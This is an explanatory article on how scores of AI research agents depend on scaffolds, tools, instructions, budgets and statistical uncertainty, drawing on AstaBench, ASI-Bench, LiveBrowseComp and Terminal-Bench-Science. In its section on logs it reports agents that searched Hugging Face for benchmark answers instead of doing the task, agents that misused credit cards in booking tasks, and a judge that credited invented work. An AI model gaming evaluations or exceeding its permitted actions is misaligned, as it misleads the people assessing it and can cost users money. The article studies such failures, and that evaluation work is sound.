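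Model B is worse in one calculation and better in the other, and both calculations are correct. We can't tell from the two published scores which model reasons better, and even with all four scores, we can tell only for a particular set of tools.

Changing the scaffold has also reversed rankings in practice. Bragg and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on E2E-Bench, the whole-project test in AstaBench, with two scaffolds. In the ReAct loop, Sonnet 4 led by 52.5% to 30.0%. In Smolagents Coder, where the model calls its tools by writing short programs, GPT-5 led by 62.8% to 47.2%. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error. On the harder version of the same test, however, GPT-5 scored 42.1% in ReAct and 30.3% in Smolagents Coder, so the results don't show that Smolagents Coder suits GPT-5 in general.

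As on CORE-Bench, the size of the effect of changing scaffolds varies by model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several Chinese models on *ASI-Bench*, a set of 60 research projects, both in their developers' own scaffolds and in Claude Code. Moving to Claude Code raised MiMo V2.5 Pro's overall score from 16.2 to 23.3, but Kimi K3's only from 36.2 to 37.1.

Giving every model the same tools makes their scores easier to compare. *SciLENS* (2026), which introduces a trained research agent, gave that agent and its competitors the same offline toolbox and database of 12 million papers, with no web search. It attributes all remaining differences to the models and their training. This is reasonable as long as readers remember that "training" can include practice with those tools. A competitor that first uses the toolbox during the test may be just as good as the trained agent when using tools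 it knows.

Some evaluations should compare agents with their own tools rather than equal ones. A laboratory deciding which research assistant to buy, for example, will use the whole product, including its search engine, databases and scaffold. If one product wins because its developer licensed a better collection of papers, that is an advantage to the laboratory. The comparison should therefore test each product as sold, on tasks like the laboratory's own, and include the price. It can show which product to buy, but it can't show which company has the better model because the tools also affect the scores.

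### How AstaBench tries to control the comparison

Existing leaderboards mixed an agent's ability with its access to information and the amount it spends. Bragg and colleagues built AstaBench partly to separate these factors.

For literature tasks, AstaBench gives agents tools to search a large collection of papers by topic, title or author, retrieve passages, and look up which papers cite a given one. The tools hide anything published on or after a cutoff date, which is 17 October 2024 for the biology questions, 1 May 2025 for the long computer science answers and 1 June 2025 for finding papers. An agent tested in 2027 will therefore search the same literature as one tested in 2025. Newer models may still have an advantage, though, because they may remember later papers from their training.

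For tasks that need code, agents get a computational notebook, which runs Python and keeps earlier results available for the next step.

Developers can also submit agents with their own tools, and the leaderboard puts every agent into one of three classes:

- **Standard:** the agent uses only the tools supplied with the task.
- **Custom interface:** the agent has its own tools, but they reach the same material, which means the dated papers for literature tasks and an equivalent sandbox for code.
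- **Fully custom:** the agent uses anything beyond that.

An agent that reranks the supplied search results with its own program has a custom interface. One that searches the live web is fully custom, as are commercial products such as Elicit. Readers can compare models fairly within the standard class, but comparing standard agents with fully custom ones is closer to comparing products.

Costs need similar treatment because companies change their prices. The leaderboard converts each agent's token use to dollars with a frozen price list. If Ai2 updates the list, it recalculates every agent's cost. The calculation includes discounts for text that a model has recently processed, but not for accepting slower service.

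The most quoted comparison from 2025 is between Asta v0, Ai2's system of specialised agents, and GPT-5 in the plain ReAct loop. Asta v0 scored 53.0% and GPT-5 scored 44.0%. These are averages of four categories:

| | Asta v0 | ReAct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 62.2% | 54.6% |
| Coding | 47.6% | 55.0% |
| Data analysis | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| Whole projects | 68.8% | 36.1% |
| Overall | 53.0% | 44.0% |
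| Average cost per problem | $3.40 | $0.31 |

Nearly all of Asta v0's nine-point lead over GPT-5 comes from whole projects. Across the other three categories, Asta v0 averages 47.7% and GPT-5 46.7%. Whole projects also account for most of Asta v0's cost, at $12.57 each. They are GPT-5's most expensive category too, but at $0.49 each.

The comparison changes the model and the tools at once, because Asta v0 is fully custom and uses a mixture of models. Other results from the same tests help separate the two effects. For whole projects, Asta v0 relies on a component called Asta Panda, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 alone in the ReAct loop scored 45.7% on whole projects, so roughly ten points of the 33-point gap could come from using Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5, and the other 23 would come from the specialised system. Asta Panda also raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% with ReAct to 38%, which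 makes it more likely that the system itself helps. But the judge in this test gave up to 39% for invented work, so the scientific value of these gains is less certain.

In April 2026, Ai2 ran six newer models in the ReAct loop. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0%, at $3.54 per problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus 4.7 beat Asta v0 at about the same cost without a specialised system. After several of their specialised agents did worse with GPT-5, Bragg and colleagues had suspected that specialised workflows might lose value as developers tune models for simple loops. The April result fits that suspicion. Running Asta v0 with Opus 4.7 would be a better test, but nobody has published such a run.

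The choice between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 depends on how much five more points are worth to the user. None of the six models scored higher than another while also costing less, so a user has to pay more for a higher score. Among the 2025 agents, a higher-scoring one could cost less. In the ReAct loop, OpenAI's o3 scored 39.4% at $0.16 per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15.3% at $0.71, despite being much cheaper per token. The weaker model often took more steps or got stuck in a loop, so the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task.

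### Searching, or confirming a remembered answer

An agent with a search tool can guess the answer from memory and use the search to check it, so its score may not reflect how well it searches.

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested six models on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to need long web searches. The models answered first with no tools, then with a search tool over a fixed collection of documents. The testers had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only unrelated documents and misleading near misses. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its four attempts was correct.

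The models answered 26.1% of the questions on average with no tools, and 6.2% with the search tool and no supporting documents. MiniMax M2.5's score fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The models could in principle have ignored the useless results and answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly search to confirm their own guesses, and that they struggle when they find no confirmation. Records of ordinary searches, with all the documents in place, support the first claim. More than half of the search queries were built on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Li and Zhao saw a similar weakness in scientific search, where the right paper often appeared in the results but the agent never opened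 it.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the instructions also changed. Without tools, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain. With search, the default instructions were to check several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the right answer, found no support for it and declined to give it would count as a failure, although a careful researcher might do the same. The experiment would have been cleaner if the models had been asked for a best guess in both conditions.

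If a model can answer 44.5% of the questions without searching, its score with search doesn't measure searching ability alone. The model could do this without having seen the questions in training, since broad general knowledge may be enough.

Checking a hunch is also a sensible way to search. A biologist who half remembers a result will look in the paper where she thinks she saw it. The method fails when the finding is too new for anyone to remember, and finding new results is a large part of why scientists need search tools.

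To test that situation, the same team wrote 335 questions that each depend on something published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With open web search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Trained people solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem harder for someone who has to search for the answers.

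The order of the models changed somewhat. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 4 on the new questions. Across all eleven models, the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.74, so BrowseComp remains a rough guide to which agents search well, though its scores are a poor measure of their ability. The new questions cover subjects such as films, sports and software flaws, and a similar set built from new scientific papers could give different numbers.

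### How much the agent is told

Instructions can do part of the agent's work, just as tools can. ASI-Bench measures how much by giving agents the same research project with four sets of instructions. The data, the required output and the grading don't change, and the agents have no external tools. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results of 18 combinations of model and scaffold:

| Instructions | Average score |
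|---|---|
| The full method, with equations, steps and settings | 50.91 |
| The general method only | 29.10 |
| The goal and the data | 26.62 |
| The goal and the data, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 |

Agents scored about half as much when they had to choose the method themselves as when they had full guidance. Scores fell by 21.8 points when agents knew which kind of method to use but lacked the details, and by another 2.5 points when they also had to choose the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is turning a method into a working procedure, and that choosing the method matters much less.

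One of their projects suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The agent gets snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict how it will look later. The full instructions give the equation that governs the pattern and explain how to solve it on a computer. The shorter version describes the equation's main features and recommends some families of solver, but the agent has to work out the equation. This is itself a scientific problem, and an agent that is excellent at carrying out procedures could still fail at it. In projects like this one, the 21.8 points reflect the loss of scientific information as well as the loss of instructions.

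Guidance can also change how two agents compare. With the full method, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, scored 62.8. With only the goal and the data, they nearly tied, at 40.7 and 40.9. Opus 5 had only one run, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain, but a benchmark would have shown a clear lead only if it supplied the method.

Most benchmarks use a single level of guidance, so readers have to check which one. Koch and colleagues always prescribe the method in BixBench3, so its top score of 0.48 should be compared with ASI-Bench's results for full guidance. Reilly and colleagues did not tell agents what mattered in their LabBench tasks, and adding one-sentence hints made a large difference.

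An agent can also get guidance during the task. *PersonaScienceBench* reruns ASI-Bench projects this way. The agent starts with only the goal and the data. A simulated researcher has to approve its plan and can offer advice taken from the project version that names the method, but never sees the reference results. The designers warn that scores from these guided runs don't measure what an agent can do alone. The scores may be more useful to a scientist who expects to supervise the agent.

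ASI-Bench agents used more tokens and time when given only the general method than when given the full method or no method at all. They averaged 6.91 million tokens and 50 minutes per project with the general method, compared with 4.35 million tokens and 38 minutes with the full method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the general method tied the agents to a particular approach but left them to reconstruct its details.

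### Limits on time, money and computing

A benchmark can limit an agent's running time, steps, tokens or spending. Each limit favours a different kind of agent.

A time limit favours fast agents. On LabBench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41% of the criteria, but Reilly and colleagues report a median of 5 minutes per task for Astra and 35 for Opus. A ten-minute limit would have cut off more than half of Opus's runs and probably turned the tie into a large win for Astra. The extra half hour hardly matters to a laboratory planning a week-long experiment.

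A limit on steps favours agents that do a lot in each one. An agent that writes a program to run ten searches may use one step where a plain loop uses ten. With a token limit, the amount of text allowed depends on how the model divides text into tokens. According to Ai2, Opus 4.7 can split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the same limit would leave it less room to work. A spending limit avoids these problems but depends on prices, so AstaBench freezes them.

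Some limits are easy to overlook. AstaBench's notebook returns a timeout message if a piece of code runs for more than five minutes, so an agent with a long calculation has to find another way to run it. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had to answer after 250 steps or once their context reached 256,000 tokens. Unlike many commercial agents, they couldn't summarise their earlier work to free up space. This made the models easier to compare, but probably lowered their scores.

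Larger budgets can raise scores. When Zhou and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Sol from "xhigh" to its most intensive setting, "ultra", its score without method guidance rose from 40.9 to 51.6, and the cost of running the benchmark rose from about $684 to $1,550. That gain is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Across different models, however, spending predicts scores poorly, since Claude Opus 5 cost $2,728 and only matched Sol's cheaper setting. The names of the settings don't help with comparisons either, because each company decides what they mean. In its April tests, for example, Ai2 ran the Claude models at "max" effort, the GPT models at "xhigh" and Gemini at "high".

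A developer can also raise a score without improving the agent at all, by running it several times and submitting the most common answer. Suppose an agent gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts will be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68.$$

The score rises by eight points, but the cost is five times as high. On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, this would look like a better agent. If the leaderboard also listed costs, readers could see that the developer had paid for the improvement.

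Two agents can differ in usefulness even when a user spends the same amount on each. For the price of one attempt by Opus 4.7 on AstaBench, a user could run GPT-5.5 twice. The second run is useful if the task is to make a program faster, because the user can time both versions and keep the faster one. But it may just leave the user with two explanations to choose between if the task is to explain why a drug changes the activity of 409 genes.

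## How precise a score is and what it averages over

Even with sound tasks, no leaks, a perfect grader and equal tools, an agent's score depends partly on luck. The designers might have chosen tasks that suit the agent unusually well or badly. The agent might also do better or worse than usual on a particular run, as when it reports 409 genes on one attempt at the mouse task and 655 on the next.

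Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 shows how much luck can affect a score. Researchers proposed 920 tasks from their own work, and Terminal-Bench kept 70 after several rounds of review. In one task, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it proves a mathematical inequality in a language that a computer can check. Each agent attempts every task three times, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. GPT-6 Astra leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 68.1%, or 143 successes in 210 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 63.3%, or 133 successes.

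### The standard error

If an agent has a probability $p$ of solving a randomly chosen task and attempts $n$ tasks once each, the typical distance between its score and $p$ is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The score falls within one standard error of $p$ about two thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. For one run of Astra on 70 tasks, the standard error is

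$$\sqrt{\frac{0.681 \times 0.319}{70}} \approx 0.056,$$

or 5.6 points.

The leaderboard's margin is only 3.2 points. The formula gives that figure when $n = 210$, and it reproduces the other leading agents' margins in the same way, so the leaderboard appears to treat all 210 attempts as independent. But three attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of three tasks. If Astra lacks the knowledge to classify the lakes, it will probably fail all three times.

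The size of this effect depends on $\rho$, the correlation between two attempts at the same task. It is 0 if one result doesn't help to predict the next, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. With $k$ attempts per task,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nk}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

This formula is for predicting how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. Someone who only wants to know how much the score would change if testers reran the same 70 tasks can replace the square bracket with $1-\rho$. For Astra, the standard errors in points are:

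| Correlation $\rho$ | Same 70 tasks again | New tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.6 |

The published margin is therefore probably too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second. Most readers care about the second, for which the standard error is between 3.2 and 5.6 points. Narrowing that range would require Astra's results on each task.

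Other benchmarks calculate their margins differently. Reilly and colleagues report 95% intervals for LabBench, which cover about two standard errors either way. Astra's 40.8% has an interval of 34 to 48%. Treating the roughly 400 yes-or-no criteria as independent would have given an interval of about 36 to 46%. The reported interval is wider, presumably because it allows for the criteria coming from only 20 tasks.

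In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard for software tasks, the margin of error reflects variation between runs. Two agents both score 58.2% but have margins of 2.8 and 3.1. A formula based only on the score and the number of attempts would give them the same margin, unless they made different numbers of attempts.

### Whether Astra beats Opus 5.5

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 4.8 points. The leaderboard's margins give a standard error of $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.6$ points for this difference, so two equally good agents would score at least this far apart about 30% of the time. If attempts at the same task always ended the same way, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and equally good agents would show a gap this large more than half the time.

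This calculation ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. A set of tasks that is easy for one is probably easy for the other too, so some of the luck cancels out. With one attempt per task, if one agent alone solves $b$ tasks and the other alone solves $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In an invented example, one agent solves 48 of the 70 tasks and the other solves 44, a gap of 5.7 points. If 8 tasks are solved only by the first agent and 4 only by the second, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points, so the gap could easily be luck. If the first agent solves everything the second does and four more, the standard error is 2.8 points, which makes the gap more convincing, although the whole lead still comes from four tasks.

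The leaderboard's totals aren't enough for this calculation, so they can't establish which of the two agents is better. Astra is more likely to be better, but a comparison that ignored the pairing would need about 800 tasks, attempted once each, for a gap of this size to be twice its standard error. Even with the widest standard errors, both agents are well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which is third with 40%.

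### Many runs, and what the logs add

Repeating every task is expensive, so many scores come from a single run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University includes results on ScienceAgentBench, the set of 102 data-analysis tasks. Several of its entries for 2025 models have only one run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks one place above o3 because it solved 11 tasks (10.78%) and o3 solved 10 (9.80%). Error bars in the leaderboard's chart show the lowest and highest scores across runs, so an agent with one run has no visible error bar, although the standard error for either of these two scores is about three percentage points.

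The leaderboard is large because it tests many combinations of models and benchmarks. When the Princeton team introduced it in 2025, it included 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Surprisingly, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy more often than it raised it.

The team also searched the logs with the help of a language model and found agents looking for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. More runs would not have exposed either problem. An agent that finds the answers online every time will have a very consistent score, and a misused credit card has the same effect on an average as any other failed task.

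### What the average hides

An overall score also combines results from different fields. These are Snorkel AI's figures for four of the agents on Terminal-Bench-Science:

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% | 54.4% | 29.8% | 10.5% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
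| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% | 62.5% | 45.8% | 8.3% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4% | 76.5% | 25.5% | 11.8% |
| Engineering | 9 | 70.4% | 63.0% | 29.6% | 18.5% |
| All tasks | 70 | 68.1% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 15.7% |

Opus 5 scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek's model overall, but they tie in the physical sciences. A physicist who chose between them by the overall score might pay much more for no benefit. The scores for individual fields are less precise than the overall score. Astra's 79.2% in the Earth sciences comes from eight tasks, so its standard error is between 8 and 14 points. The life sciences include only one task from ecology and evolution, which is very little evidence of how an agent would do in that field.

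### Completed steps and completed projects

Terminal-Bench-Science gives no credit for a mostly completed task. Benchmarks that give partial credit can produce high averages for agents that rarely finish anything. If a project has ten independent steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes about 3% of such projects ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$). To complete half of them, it would need to get each step right about 93% of the time.

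In practice, failures are rarely independent. Some projects are harder than others, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. All of the invented agents below get 70% of their steps right on average:

| How the failures are distributed | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Every project has exactly three wrong steps | 0% |
| Each step fails independently | 3% |
| Half the projects are easy (90% of steps right) and half are hard (50%) | 17% |
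| The first mistake ruins all later steps | 50% |
| Seven projects in ten are perfect and the rest fail completely | 70% |

In the fourth row, the agent gets each step right about 93% of the time until its first mistake.

A step score of 70% is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 70%. On E2E-Bench-Hard, the best 2025 agent finished only 3% of its projects, so its failed steps were spread across nearly every project rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones.

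### One success or success every time

Testers can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, or only if all of them do. For a task that an agent solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k.$$

If an agent has probability $p = 0.68$ of solving a task on each of three independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, $1 - (1 - p)^3$, and a 31% chance of succeeding all three times, $p^3$. These formulas apply to one task at a time. An agent that always solves 68% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 68% whether the benchmark requires one success per task or three.

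Astra made three attempts at each of 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks and succeeded 143 times. This total doesn't show how consistently it solves individual tasks. The successes could come from as few as 48 tasks or from all 70, and Astra could have succeeded on all three attempts at as few as 3 tasks or as many as 47.

OpenAI gives more informative results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can figure out how a compiled program works without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had the same chance of success on every task, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so there must be many tasks it rarely or never solves. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so a few more attempts were enough to solve almost all the tasks it had failed.

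The rule for scoring repeated attempts at a task should match how people will use the agent. If a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof, one success is enough because the user can discard the failures. A biologist who gets three different gene counts from three attempts has no such check, so she needs to know how often the agent gets every attempt at a task right.

### Comparing agents with people

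A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would do. Benchmark designers therefore sometimes rescale an agent's score $S$ so that 0 stands for guessing or doing nothing and 1 for human performance:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - S_0}{H - S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the score for guessing and $H$ is the human score. If guessing gives 25% and people score 75%, an agent with 60% has a normalised score of 0.70. If the same people score 90% when they have another day, the agent's normalised score falls to 0.54, although its work hasn't changed.

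The tools people are given matter in the same way. A statistician who has to write every test from scratch is a weak baseline for an agent with a full statistics package. Motivation matters too, because a contractor who earns the same fee for skipping a question has less reason to persist than a scientist whose own paper depends on the answer. A human score of 75% from 20 attempts at different tasks also has a standard error of almost 10 points.

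Claims that agents match or beat people can refer to quite different standards. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline measures how efficiently people use their actions, not how long they take. Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions in the REE benchmark by improving programs that already worked, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). This doesn't show that it would beat an expert who had the same starting program and the same 12 hours to improve it.

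Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Reading Astra's score

Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 68.1% on Terminal-Bench's scientific research tasks, slightly higher than OpenAI's own figure of 64.6%. Scientists contributed the tasks, but Terminal-Bench accepted only work with checkable outputs and excluded literature review and hypothesis generation. It was also designed so that the best models would solve only 10 to 20% of the tasks at release. The score therefore doesn't measure what share of scientific work Astra can do.

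Choosing hard tasks also affects comparisons with older models. Reviewers used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether tasks were difficult enough, so tasks that those two found easy were less likely to be included. Reviewers didn't screen tasks against Astra in the same way. The rise in the top score from 30.0% in August to 68.1% therefore probably overstates the progress somewhat, although a gap of 38 points is too large for selection alone to explain.

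The source of a score matters even more for Fable 5.1, which scored 40% on the leaderboard and 52.6% in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave 29.0% and 24.7%, close to the leaderboard's 30.0% and 21.4%, so Anthropic's set-up doesn't seem to raise every model's score. Safeguards on Fable 5.1 passed some biology tasks to Opus 5, but this probably doesn't explain the low leaderboard score, because that score is about the same in the physical and Earth sciences as in the life sciences. OpenAI's launch table used Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 and figures matching the leaderboard for Opus 5 and Fable 5, so it compared scores from different testers in one row.

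Leakage could also affect the score. Snorkel AI reports that testers run an agent that tries to cheat during review, and that final grading takes place outside the working environment of the agent being evaluated. These precautions make it harder to pass by reading the tests or exploiting a shortcut, but they don't prevent a model from training on the tasks, which are public, or on the research behind them. Closed-book runs and a review of Astra's logs would help show whether the model had an unfair advantage.

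Astra ran in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, both at maximum effort. The leaderboard therefore compares combinations of model, scaffold and effort setting. A laboratory that uses Astra in another scaffold or at lower effort may get different results.

Task-specific tests grade the agent's work, and several people review each task. Similar checks have missed problems before. Terminal-Bench (2026) had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of its main benchmark, after which one agent's score rose by 12.1%. If the science tasks contain as many faults, correcting them could change Astra's score by more than the published margin. Running the agent more times wouldn't reduce this error.

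The leaderboard's ±3.2 corresponds to a 95% range of about 62 to 74%, but if attempts at the same task nearly always end the same way, the range is closer to 57 to 79%. Astra, running in Codex at maximum effort, therefore probably solves about three fifths to three quarters of new tasks like these. It is clearly ahead of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its lead over Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.
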